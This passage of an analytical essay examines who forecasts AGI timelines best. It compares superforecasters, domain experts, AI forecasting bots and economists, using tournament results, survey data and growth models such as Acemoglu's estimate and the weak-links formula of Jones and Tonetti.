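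*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, notes that people who forecast superbly in one domain don't necessarily do so in others. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) summarises an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. Crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas, so good calibration overall doesn't guarantee good calibration on a particular subject.

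### The AI questions in a 2022 tournament

The best direct comparison of superforecasters and domain experts comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 of them forecast threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Members of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant.

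Both groups underestimated AI progress. Three of the questions were about benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Another was about AI achieving a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability | Experts' divided by superforecasters' |
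|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups, by contrast, overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Superforecasters expected less change than experts did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture and less accurate on AI. The two groups may therefore have scored about the same overall partly because of the choice of questions, since a tournament with more AI benchmarks and fewer climate technologies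 would have favoured the experts.

Neither group's members individually did better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and another that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned rare events that didn't occur, or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat trend extrapolation. On a topic with a steep and steady trend, a forecaster may need little more than trend extrapolation and a reason to believe that the trend will last.

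Accuracy on the 38 questions was also unrelated to participants' views on long-run risks. The most accurate quarter had views on this century's dangers similar to those of the other participants, so the scores don't help identify which views to trust.

One XPT question about AGI itself asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one (0.99 / 0.91). The question can therefore provide little evidence in favour of forecasters who expect AGI much later than 2030, even if they are right about that year.

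### How much four related surprises can prove

The last column of the table shows one group's probability divided by the other's, which measures how strongly the outcome favours the first group's forecast. If the four AI outcomes were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 to one in favour of the experts. But the outcomes are far from independent, because better language models raised scores on all of these tests. Someone who underestimated the models would probably miss every question.

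Satopää and colleagues compare independent questions to a fair exam, in which the answer to one question doesn't give away the next. When questions are related, the effective number is smaller. A standard formula, for n questions with an average correlation of ρ, is

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The table applies it to the four AI questions and shrinks the evidence in proportion. The correlations are assumed, and the adjustment is only rough.

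| Assumed correlation | Effective number of questions | Odds in favour of the experts' forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 65 to 1 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 9 to 1 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 4 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 to 1 |

A correlation of about 0.7 seems reasonable for questions this similar. Someone who began with even odds would then be about 80% confident that the experts had the better picture of AI in 2022. This is far from showing that superforecasters reason badly. They gave the four outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and if the outcomes amount to little more than a single surprise, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would be this surprised about one time in ten.

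The bias, information and noise model can't settle the matter either, because it needs many separate events to distinguish a biased forecaster from an unlucky one. Four questions also can't show whether a forecaster lacked evidence or handled it poorly. A superforecaster who had never heard of scaling laws, the regular improvement of models with more data and computing power, would have given low probabilities even if they reasoned well.

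The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest from 2021 to 2023 in which superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated benchmark progress by the widest margin. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, but superforecasters kept underestimating progress. This is the most damaging evidence against the superforecasters, because how forecasters adjust after a surprise is a better indication of skill than whether they were surprised. However, it covers only two years and a handful of benchmarks. The best-calibrated forecasts came from Steinhardt and the crowd on Metaculus, so knowing machine learning was evidently not the only way to do well.

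### Forecasts of 2025 and 2026

In a survey by the website AI Digest, 421 people forecast AI's progress during 2025. Most were early in their careers, many worked in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
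| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

This is a much better record on benchmarks than the XPT's. The respondents were also fairly well calibrated. The ranges they thought 80% likely to contain the answer did so about 77% of the time across all questions, but only 58% of the time on revenue questions.

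People who think AGI is near did not do best, even in such a fast year. On the AI research benchmarks, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored −0.014 on average, and those who expected them later scored +0.059, on a leaderboard running from about −6 to 2. Epoch AI calculates that a difference at least this large would arise by chance 39% of the time.

A year of benchmark results does little to show whose AGI timeline is right, because people who agree about next year's scores can still disagree about what those scores imply for AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who had a median AGI date of around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades. Much of their disagreement is about how far progress on benchmarks counts as progress towards AGI. A superforecaster could forecast every benchmark perfectly and still have no special insight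 into that question.

LEAP asked superforecasters and experts how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and the superforecasters did no better. When the survey opened that spring, the best measured model could manage an hour and a half. Both groups forecast about three and a half hours, which implied a doubling roughly every seven months. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR added Anthropic's Mythos model to its results, at three hours and six minutes, before the survey closed. Part of the miss came from starting with an outdated published figure, an error that an Anthropic employee who had used Mythos could have avoided without any forecasting talent.

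Most of the other LEAP forecasts that Todd compared with outcomes were also too low. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd himself forecast that models would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, at the end of 2026. His forecast was well above every group's average, but models reached 53% a year early.

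Todd chose which forecasts to compare, and his own are among them. He reports his failures, including two formal forecasts that were much too slow, so he doesn't seem to have skewed the result to look good. The larger problem is again that the questions are related. When nearly everything goes faster than expected, whoever gave the highest numbers scores best, whether from insight or from a habit of guessing high. The exceptions help distinguish the two. AI Digest's respondents overestimated SWE-bench Verified and public concern about AI, Todd may have been too optimistic about revenue, and most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now.

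Some of the errors had simple causes. Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, so Todd points out that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees the first rise and expects another two percentage points will guess far too low. Specialists learn this early, but a superforecaster could learn it in an afternoon. If missing knowledge like this explains most of the gap, the gap should close quickly.

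The gap between superforecasters and experts does seem to be closing. LEAP asked its panel in 2025, and again in the spring of 2026, how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts' forecast. Deference to experts could explain why superforecasters' views moved closer to theirs, but not why superforecasters now expect this milestone and AGI sooner than the experts do. It will take some years to find out whether the new forecasts are better.

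### AI forecasters

Superforecasting was a rare human skill until recently. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a team of the best AI forecasters, or bots, by 20 points per question. By the spring of 2026, the gap was 1.25 points. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that it was 0.26 points in the latest season. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by luck about 94% of the time. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

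ForecastBench, a separate test that the Forecasting Research Institute runs, provides similar evidence. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026. However, the human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute has to adjust for differences in question difficulty. *The copier line* raises another doubt, which is that entrants can see the current market price on questions taken from prediction markets. None of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench demonstrably beat that price, so an AI that stays close to it will look skilled because of the crowd's skill.

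Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, argued early in the year that AI does well where data is plentiful, and that the long-range questions that depend most on judgement had not yet resolved (*What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, 2026). That is fair, but superforecasters have no scores on those long-range questions either. Good Judgment also pointed to superforecasters' large lead on market questions, but by July an AI system from the company Cassi ranked above them on those questions.

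In LEAP's fifth wave, superforecasters' median forecast was that AI would beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028, while AI experts said 2030 and the public said 2033. Forecasting is the subject superforecasters know best, and they expected faster progress in it than the AI experts did. This counts against the idea that superforecasters are too cautious to predict rapid change in AI.

Forecasting skill is also becoming cheap. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking an AI forecaster whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. In five minutes and for $8, it gave a 7% chance. Another AI said 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5 to 10%. These forecasts are close, but nobody will know for years whether they are accurate. When the same AI forecasters gave only a 1 to 2% chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI, the blog's author concluded that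 the question was probably outside what they are good at. People who dislike a superforecaster's date for AGI can make the same objection, and there is not yet a record of long-range forecasts to refute them.

If the skill carries over to AGI, cheap AI forecasters help AI company researchers more than they help superforecasters. In the earlier model, two forecasters have advantages that offset each other, and each is right 70% of the time. If the insider can safely show the private evidence to an AI forecaster with excellent judgement, the insider's accuracy rises to 82%. The superforecaster already has the judgement but can't get the evidence, so stays at 70%.

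## Where economists' knowledge of technology adoption matters

The case for listening to economists about AGI is that they know how new technologies spread and why these often affect output less than engineers expect. They have no unreleased models and no forecasting tournament scores. How much their knowledge of adoption helps depends on which event an AGI forecast is about.

### Three dates for one technology

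Suppose that in 2032 a company builds a system that can do every non-physical job. By 2035 it is cheap and reliable enough for ordinary employers, and by 2045 it has visibly raised economic growth. People could call any of these years the arrival of AGI. Insiders at AI companies are best placed to predict the 2032 date, and economists know most about what determines the 2045 date. The 2035 date depends on both engineering and prices.

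LEAP's question is about the 2035 event, because it defines AGI as being on sale and costing at most five times as much as human labour. Karger and colleagues set a stricter limit in their own survey. AI counts as having an ability only if the computing costs no more than a professional's 2025 salary for the same time and the AI is about as reliable as the professional.

A cost limit can delay AGI by years. If the first system costs 100 times as much as the people it could replace, its cost must fall 20-fold to meet LEAP's limit, which takes about 4.3 halvings (log₂ 20). Matching a salary would take a 100-fold fall, or about 6.6 halvings.

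| Time for the cost to halve | Delay under LEAP's limit | Delay if AI must cost no more than people |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.2 years | 3.3 years |
| 1 year | 4.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 2 years | 8.6 years | 13.3 years |

Engineers can estimate how quickly models will become more efficient. But the price of computing also depends on demand, and a system that could do any desk job would create enormous demand for chips. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the supply of capital adjusts slowly between now and 2030, so that part of the gain from AI goes to the owners of capital as higher returns. If the supply of chips also adjusts slowly, AGI could stay expensive for some time after engineers have made it efficient.

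Diffusion, the spread of AGI through the economy, comes after the date that LEAP respondents are asked to forecast. An economist who answers 2055 because hospitals and law firms will be slow to adopt AI is forecasting diffusion instead.

### Why adoption takes time

Economists expect long lags because earlier technologies had them. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) summarises a Goldman Sachs forecast which assumes that productivity booms start about 20 years after a breakthrough, when about half of businesses have adopted it. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put the lag for electricity at about 30 years.

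Part of the delay comes from the other changes a firm has to make. A law firm that buys an AI system has to decide who checks its work and who is liable for its mistakes. Power plants and data centres take years to build, and money spent on them may not raise productivity until much later. AI could spread faster than electricity did, since most offices already have the computers and connections to use it, but that removes only one of these delays.

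Even after everyone has adopted a technology, the tasks it can't do may hold output back. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks weak links. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)),

where σ is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. The table applies the formula to software, which is about 2% of GDP, and to all cognitive work, which they take to be a third.

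| Elasticity σ | GDP gain from unlimited software | GDP gain from unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 (and put the 19% figure at 18%). Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, and note that published estimates range from below one to above one. Charles Jones is an author of both papers, so the value varies considerably even within one economist's work.

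History provides some support for a low value. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, yet growth did not speed up. They got these shares from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, an approach they call a "heroic measurement". In their baseline estimate, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers, but that minimum drops to 0.1 if automation was half as fast as these shares imply.

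Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future, in a model where automation speeds up research as well as production. If machines keep improving at the pace of the past 70 years, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If they improve everywhere as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth reaches nearly 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If machines were infinitely good at 95% of tasks and could never do the rest, output would rise by a factor of 20^(0.3/0.7) ≈ 3.6, and growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5%.

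Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. This objection to Jones is partly about AI and partly about economics.

An economist can therefore expect AGI soon and still forecast modest growth. Jones accepts that AI's abilities will keep growing very rapidly, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). But in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that growth accelerates only once the vast majority of weak links are gone. AGI that could do all cognitive work but no physical work would leave many of those links in place. So a forecast of 2.5% growth is poor evidence that AGI is far away, or that the forecaster thinks it is.

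### Acemoglu's estimate and its rivals

The best-known low estimate comes from the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu. In Cunningham's summary, Acemoglu starts from a 2023 study that found about 20% of US work tasks exposed to AI. Firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, so AI affects 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6% of all tasks. On each of them, it saves an average of 27% of the labour cost:

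0.046 × 0.27 ≈ 1.2%.

Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by at most 0.71% over ten years, or about 0.07% a year. This is smaller than the saving on labour because labour is only part of the cost of production, with an implied share of about 57%. He lowers the ten-year figure to 0.53% because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

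The 4.6% assumption matters most. If AI instead affected half of all tasks and saved half of the labour cost, the same formula would give 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.57 ≈ 14%, or 20 times as much. Acemoglu's calculation assumes that AI will remain limited, so it can't be used to show that it will.

| Forecast | Effect on growth | Assumption about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points a year more | Affects 4.6% of tasks within ten years |
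| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 to 1.3 points a year more | Acemoglu's formula with more generous inputs, or a boost like that from electricity or computers |
| Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh | Growth of about 18% a year | Can do all work within 20 years |
| GATE, a model from Epoch AI | Growth of 30% a year by 2035 | Improves as investment in computing rises, until it can do most tasks |

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computation they require and assume that the most computation AI can handle in a task grows exponentially. In their model, once machines can do nearly everything, a shortage of workers no longer limits output, and wages collapse by about 85%. In the GATE model, investment buys computing power, which automates more tasks, which raises output and pays for further investment. Its lead author, Ege Erdil, does not personally expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

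Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* found that adding bottlenecks such as labour frictions and uncertain investors slowed growth in its model less than the modellers had expected. It concludes that nobody should be very confident either that explosive growth is impossible or that it is certain. This seems reasonable, since the models' results depend so heavily on their inputs.

After comparing such forecasts, Cunningham concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, Acemoglu and Korinek could accept each other's formulas and still disagree about how capable AI will become. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks the gap is largely about weak links, which would make it a disagreement about economics. Tawil, in *The AI Labor Debate*, attributes the gap to both the pace of AI progress and the barriers to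 adoption. One can test these explanations by asking people what they expect from the economy if AI reaches a stated level of capability.

### The survey by Karger and colleagues

Karger and colleagues ran a survey between October 2025 and February 2026 that took about eight hours to complete. They invited 4,866 experts, and 147 (3%) completed it. After removing people who did not fit the categories, they had 69 economists, 27 AI industry staff and 25 AI policy specialists. They group the last two as "AI experts". They also surveyed 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

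The economists who answered were younger, less experienced and less cited than those invited. Only 35% came from North America, although the questions were about the US economy, and just two came from the pool of well-known economists. Weighting the answers by experience and continent made little difference, but this weighting can't correct for interest in AI, and economists willing to spend a full working day on the subject probably think it's important.

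Respondents read three scenarios for the end of 2030 and gave the probability that each would be the one a panel of experts most often chose as the best match to reality.

| Scenario | AI in software work | Other abilities | Economists' mean probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Handles half of the freelance jobs that take a person eight hours | Reviews literature like a capable PhD student; robots unload dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% |
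| Moderate | Handles nearly all freelance jobs of up to five days | Writes publishable novels; taxis drive themselves anywhere people can drive | 47.4% |
| Rapid | Matches or beats every human freelancer | Does years of research in months or days; runs companies as well as very good chief executives | 14.0% |

Economists gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined 61%, compared with 55% from superforecasters and 62% from AI experts. These figures don't fit economists' reputation, as described by Ben Casselman of *The New York Times*, who wrote that they had often treated AI with "a skepticism bordering on dismissiveness" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2026).

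In February 2026, LEAP gave its own panel a shorter version of the survey. Its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, compared with 15% from LEAP's computer scientists. The economists' figure was twice the median in Karger and colleagues' sample, which may be because the LEAP economists specialise in AI or because most of them answered later.

The groups' answers were not fully independent. Respondents read in the survey that LEAP's experts had earlier expected 29.8% of panellists to choose slow progress, 47.9% moderate and 22.3% rapid. The economists' mean for moderate progress is within a percentage point of the 47.9% they had just read.

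The 14% is also not a probability of AGI by 2030. The rapid scenario includes robots that can work in any home, which AGI doesn't require. But a panel could choose the rapid scenario even if the world fell well short of its description, as long as the moderate scenario fit even worse.

Respondents then forecast annual US GDP growth, both overall and assuming the rapid scenario comes true. The table gives the medians.

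| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, if rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

An economy growing at 3.5% a year doubles in 20 years, and one growing at 5.3% doubles in a little over 13. So the gap between economists and AI experts in the last column is substantial, though both groups' forecasts are far below the 30% in GATE. The economists were also very uncertain, with a median 80% range of 1% to 7% for the late 2040s under rapid progress.

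Karger and colleagues report that many economists cited the slow spread of earlier technologies. Others mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Several pointed out that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth.

That last argument depends on whether past growth is a good guide. In every past economy, people had to do the tasks that machines couldn't, and AGI would by definition end this for nearly all non-physical work. Economists might reply that physical tasks would remain, and that earlier automation removed many bottlenecks without speeding up growth. Still, the survey displayed a chart of past growth rates prominently beside the questions, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have anchored on those rates. Hiding the chart from a random half of respondents would show how much it influenced their answers.

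The economists' medians are also low compared with what some of their colleagues' models produce. The median economist expects annual GDP growth of 3.3% to 2030 under rapid progress and 2.0% under slow progress, a difference that makes GDP about 7% larger after five years ((1.033 / 1.020)^5 ≈ 1.065). In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, GDP in 2030 is 32% larger than it would be without AI. But that scenario assumes that AI actually does almost half of today's cognitive work, while the survey's scenarios specify what AI can do, so slow adoption could account for much of the gap.

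### What the economists disagree about

Karger and colleagues tested Cunningham's claim by breaking down the variance of the growth forecasts, which measures how widely they spread around their average. They first merged the slow and moderate scenarios, leaving only rapid and not rapid. Then they pooled the forecasters' probability distributions and divided the total variance into each forecaster's own uncertainty and disagreement between forecasters, both about growth in a given scenario and about which scenario will happen.

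They illustrate the method with two invented forecasters.

| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Expected growth if rapid | Expected growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| B | 10% | 6.0% | 2.4% |

Both have a standard deviation of 0.9 points if progress is rapid and 0.6 otherwise. The average chance of rapid progress is 25%, and A supplies 40 / (40 + 10) = 80% of it. The pooled forecast for rapid progress is therefore 0.8 × 8.0 + 0.2 × 6.0 = 7.6%. The same weighting gives 2.24% otherwise, a gap of 5.36 points. The four parts follow:

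1. **Uncertainty about growth within a scenario:** 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² ≈ 0.47.
2. **Disagreement about growth within a scenario:** The forecasters' expectations have a variance of 0.64 if progress is rapid and 0.04 otherwise, so this part is 0.25 × 0.64 + 0.75 × 0.04 ≈ 0.19.
3. **Uncertainty about which scenario will happen:** For a forecaster who gives rapid progress a probability p, this is p(1 − p) times the squared gap. The average is 0.165 × 5.36² ≈ 4.74.
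4. **Disagreement about the scenarios' probabilities:** The variance of 40% and 10% is 0.0225, and 0.0225 × 5.36² ≈ 0.65.

The total is about 6.05. The next table compares the shares in this example with those for the economists' actual forecasts of growth to 2030.

| Part of the variance | Invented example | Real economists |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 7.8% | 78.7% |
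| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 3.1% | 16.1% |
| Uncertainty about which scenario | 78% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about the scenarios' probabilities | 11% | 0.3% |

Most of the real variance comes from each economist's own stated uncertainty. The rest is disagreement between economists, and about 98% of that (16.1 / (16.1 + 0.3)) is about growth within a scenario. Karger and colleagues conclude, contrary to Cunningham, that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy.

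Economists disagree about AI despite the 0.3% figure. The middle half of them gave the slow scenario probabilities ranging from 16.8% to 60%. Their disagreement about rapid progress contributes little variance because the method multiplies it by the squared gap in growth between the scenarios, which the published figures imply is only about one percentage point. If the economists had expected rapid progress to add five points, the same disagreement about its probability would have contributed 25 times as much variance.

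Merging the slow and moderate scenarios also misclassifies some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. For example, two economists who both rule out rapid progress will expect different growth if they assign different probabilities to slow and moderate progress. A rough calculation suggests that the effect is modest. Once rapid progress is excluded, forecasts of the slow scenario's probability have a standard deviation of about 0.37, and the median growth forecasts for the two scenarios differ by 0.6 points. This gives a variance of (0.37 × 0.6)² ≈ 0.05, or about 2% of the total, which is several times the published 0.3% but well below 16.1%.

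Karger and colleagues also note that each scenario combines abilities as different as coding and housework, so two people can imagine quite different AI under the same label. Some apparent disagreement about economics may therefore be disagreement about AI, which would weaken the case against Cunningham. They think the effect is small because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

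Each conclusion may be right about a different group of people. Cunningham compared published forecasts, including some based on the assumption that AI will soon do all work. Karger and colleagues concede that their sample may not include the most extreme believers in rapid progress. They also capped growth forecasts at 10% when they pooled them, which limits the influence of anyone who expects explosive growth. Forecasting markets fit Karger and colleagues' account better. In October 2025, these markets forecast rapid gains in AI's abilities but fairly flat economic variables, according to Cunningham's *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (2025).

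None of this explains why people disagree about *when* AGI will arrive. The variance is in forecasts of GDP growth, and two economists who both forecast 2.5% may expect AGI decades apart. To split up disagreement about AGI dates in the same way, researchers would have to ask forecasters for a date under different assumptions about what drives AI progress, such as whether investment in computing keeps growing, and how likely each assumption is.

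### Investment in computing

Economic limits on investment can affect when AGI arrives. Companies improve AI partly by spending more on computing, and they can't keep raising that spending faster than the economy grows. Karger and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that five large technology companies made $448 billion in capital investments in 2025. World output is roughly $100 trillion, so if the companies' spending doubled every year, it would reach a tenth of world output after log₂(10,000 / 448) ≈ 4.5 years, around 2030. Somewhere near that level, growth in spending would have to slow, and progress might slow with it. Someone who accepts this argument should give AGI a relatively high chance of arriving in the next few years and a lower chance in each year after that.

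In GATE, a planner maximising everyone's welfare over time would have invested about $25 trillion in AI in 2025. Private investors receive only part of the benefit and may lose their money to a rival, so they will spend much less. How much less depends on profits, interest rates and how quickly customers adopt AI. Adoption therefore affects when AGI arrives, because slow adoption means less revenue to pay for the next generation of models.

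AI company executives have better evidence than economists about investment over the next year or two because they know which chips and data centres they have ordered, though their companies' researchers may not know this. Economists are better placed to judge whether lenders and shareholders will keep funding that investment over longer periods, but less so if this boom turns out to be unlike earlier ones.

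### Whether computing power can replace researchers

Insiders who expect AGI soon often expect AI to do the research that leads to it. Having AI do the research works well if computing power can replace human researchers, but less well if research also needs something that remains scarce, such as computing power for experiments.

Jones and Tonetti's formula shows roughly how much the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power matters. If labour accounts for half the cost of AI research, and AI provides unlimited research labour while the computing power for experiments stays fixed, research speeds up by a factor of 2^(σ / (1 − σ)), where σ is the elasticity. This factor is 1.35 if the elasticity is 0.3, two if it is 0.5 and eight if it is 0.75, and there is no limit if it is one or more. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast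 as before, mostly because of AI, which fits poorly with an elasticity of 0.3. But labour's true share may not be half, and some of the speed-up may come from additional computing power.

Economists also know that ideas tend to get harder to find. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, the growth rate of the stock of ideas, Q, is proportional to R / Q³, where R is the amount of research. Each time the stock doubles, it takes 2³ = 8 times as much research to keep ideas growing at the same rate. If AI research is similar, a vast increase in the number of automated researchers might not accelerate progress for long. But the exponent comes from studies of other kinds of research, and it may be lower or higher for AI.

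Korinek and colleagues find that faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030, even in their extreme scenario, because physical tasks hold research back. They call this a likely lower bound, since their model leaves out some of the ways research and automation speed each other up. The estimate also covers research across the whole economy, much of which needs laboratories, while AI research mostly needs computers. The result therefore gives little reason to doubt that AI could speed up its own development. The paper also assumes a pace of AI improvement in each scenario rather than predicting it.

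People at AI companies have better evidence than economists on whether computing power can replace AI researchers, but economists have better methods for analysing it. Estimating how easily one can substitute for the other (the elasticity of substitution) requires records of how many people worked on a problem, how much computing power their experiments used and how much the models improved. AI companies have these records but publish little of them. An engineer may see that experiments are waiting for chips without knowing how much this slows overall progress. Economists know how to calculate that, but they have to use figures from other industries.

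## What happens when the groups share their evidence

If forecasters disagree about AGI only because they have seen different evidence, they should agree once they have shared all of it. If they still disagree, they must reason differently, have started from different assumptions, or have failed to share something important. The Forecasting Research Institute has come close to testing this twice, by bringing superforecasters and experts together for long discussions.

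### What a full exchange should do

Different starting assumptions can leave forecasters disagreeing even if they share all their evidence and reason perfectly. Suppose that, before seeing any evidence, one forecaster gives AGI by 2040 a 10% chance and another gives it 50%. They pool their evidence and agree on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if AGI arrives by 2040 than if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, each multiplies their starting odds by that ratio.

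| Likelihood ratio | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no information) | 10% | 50% | 40 |
| 3 | 25% | 75% | 50 |
| 100 | 92% | 99% | 7 |

Moderate evidence raises both forecasts but widens the gap between them, and only very strong evidence brings them together. So if the groups still disagree after sharing their evidence honestly, that doesn't prove that anyone reasoned badly.

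On Christensen's view, forecasters who count each other as peers should move closer even before either has given a reason.

### The 2022 tournament

The XPT ran from June to October 2022. Its recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, promised to team up superforecasters with subject experts, who would write explanations to persuade others. Participants went through four stages, refining their individual forecasts and their reasons with their teams, and could win prizes for good explanations (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). Because the institute couldn't wait decades to score the long-range forecasts, it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say.

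The tournament's question about when Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists also covered 2050 and 2100. Only some of the 169 participants answered it. The table gives their medians.

| Group | People who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

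The experts as a whole include the five AI experts, along with specialists in nuclear weapons, biological threats and existential risk in general.

Five people are far too few to represent AI experts. Even if they were a random sample, we could be about 94% confident (1 − 2 × 0.5⁵) only that the median for all AI experts lies between the lowest and highest of the five answers. To be that confident, we would have to give the full range of answers instead of 46%.

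Slightly more people answered a question about when "advanced AI" would arrive. This was defined as a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it as a machine, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn an old Atari game. The median forecast was 2060 among 32 to 34 superforecasters and 2046 among nine AI experts.

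Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views during four months of discussion about existential threats. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence as good Bayesians would, but less puzzling if people were looking for confirmation of what they already thought, especially on distant questions where they wouldn't soon be proved wrong. In support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were. However, someone could make such forecasts because they sincerely think that AI will be safe until it becomes much more capable. Good Bayesians who start from different assumptions also need not converge.

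On AGI itself, Hadshar reports that the standard deviation of forecasts for the Bostrom question fell by 42% among superforecasters and roughly tripled among AI experts. For advanced AI, it fell by 38% among superforecasters and rose by 35% among AI experts. Superforecasters came to agree more with one another, perhaps because they started out knowing less about the subject and learned the same things. The increase among AI experts means little, because one person's change of mind can triple the standard deviation of five answers.

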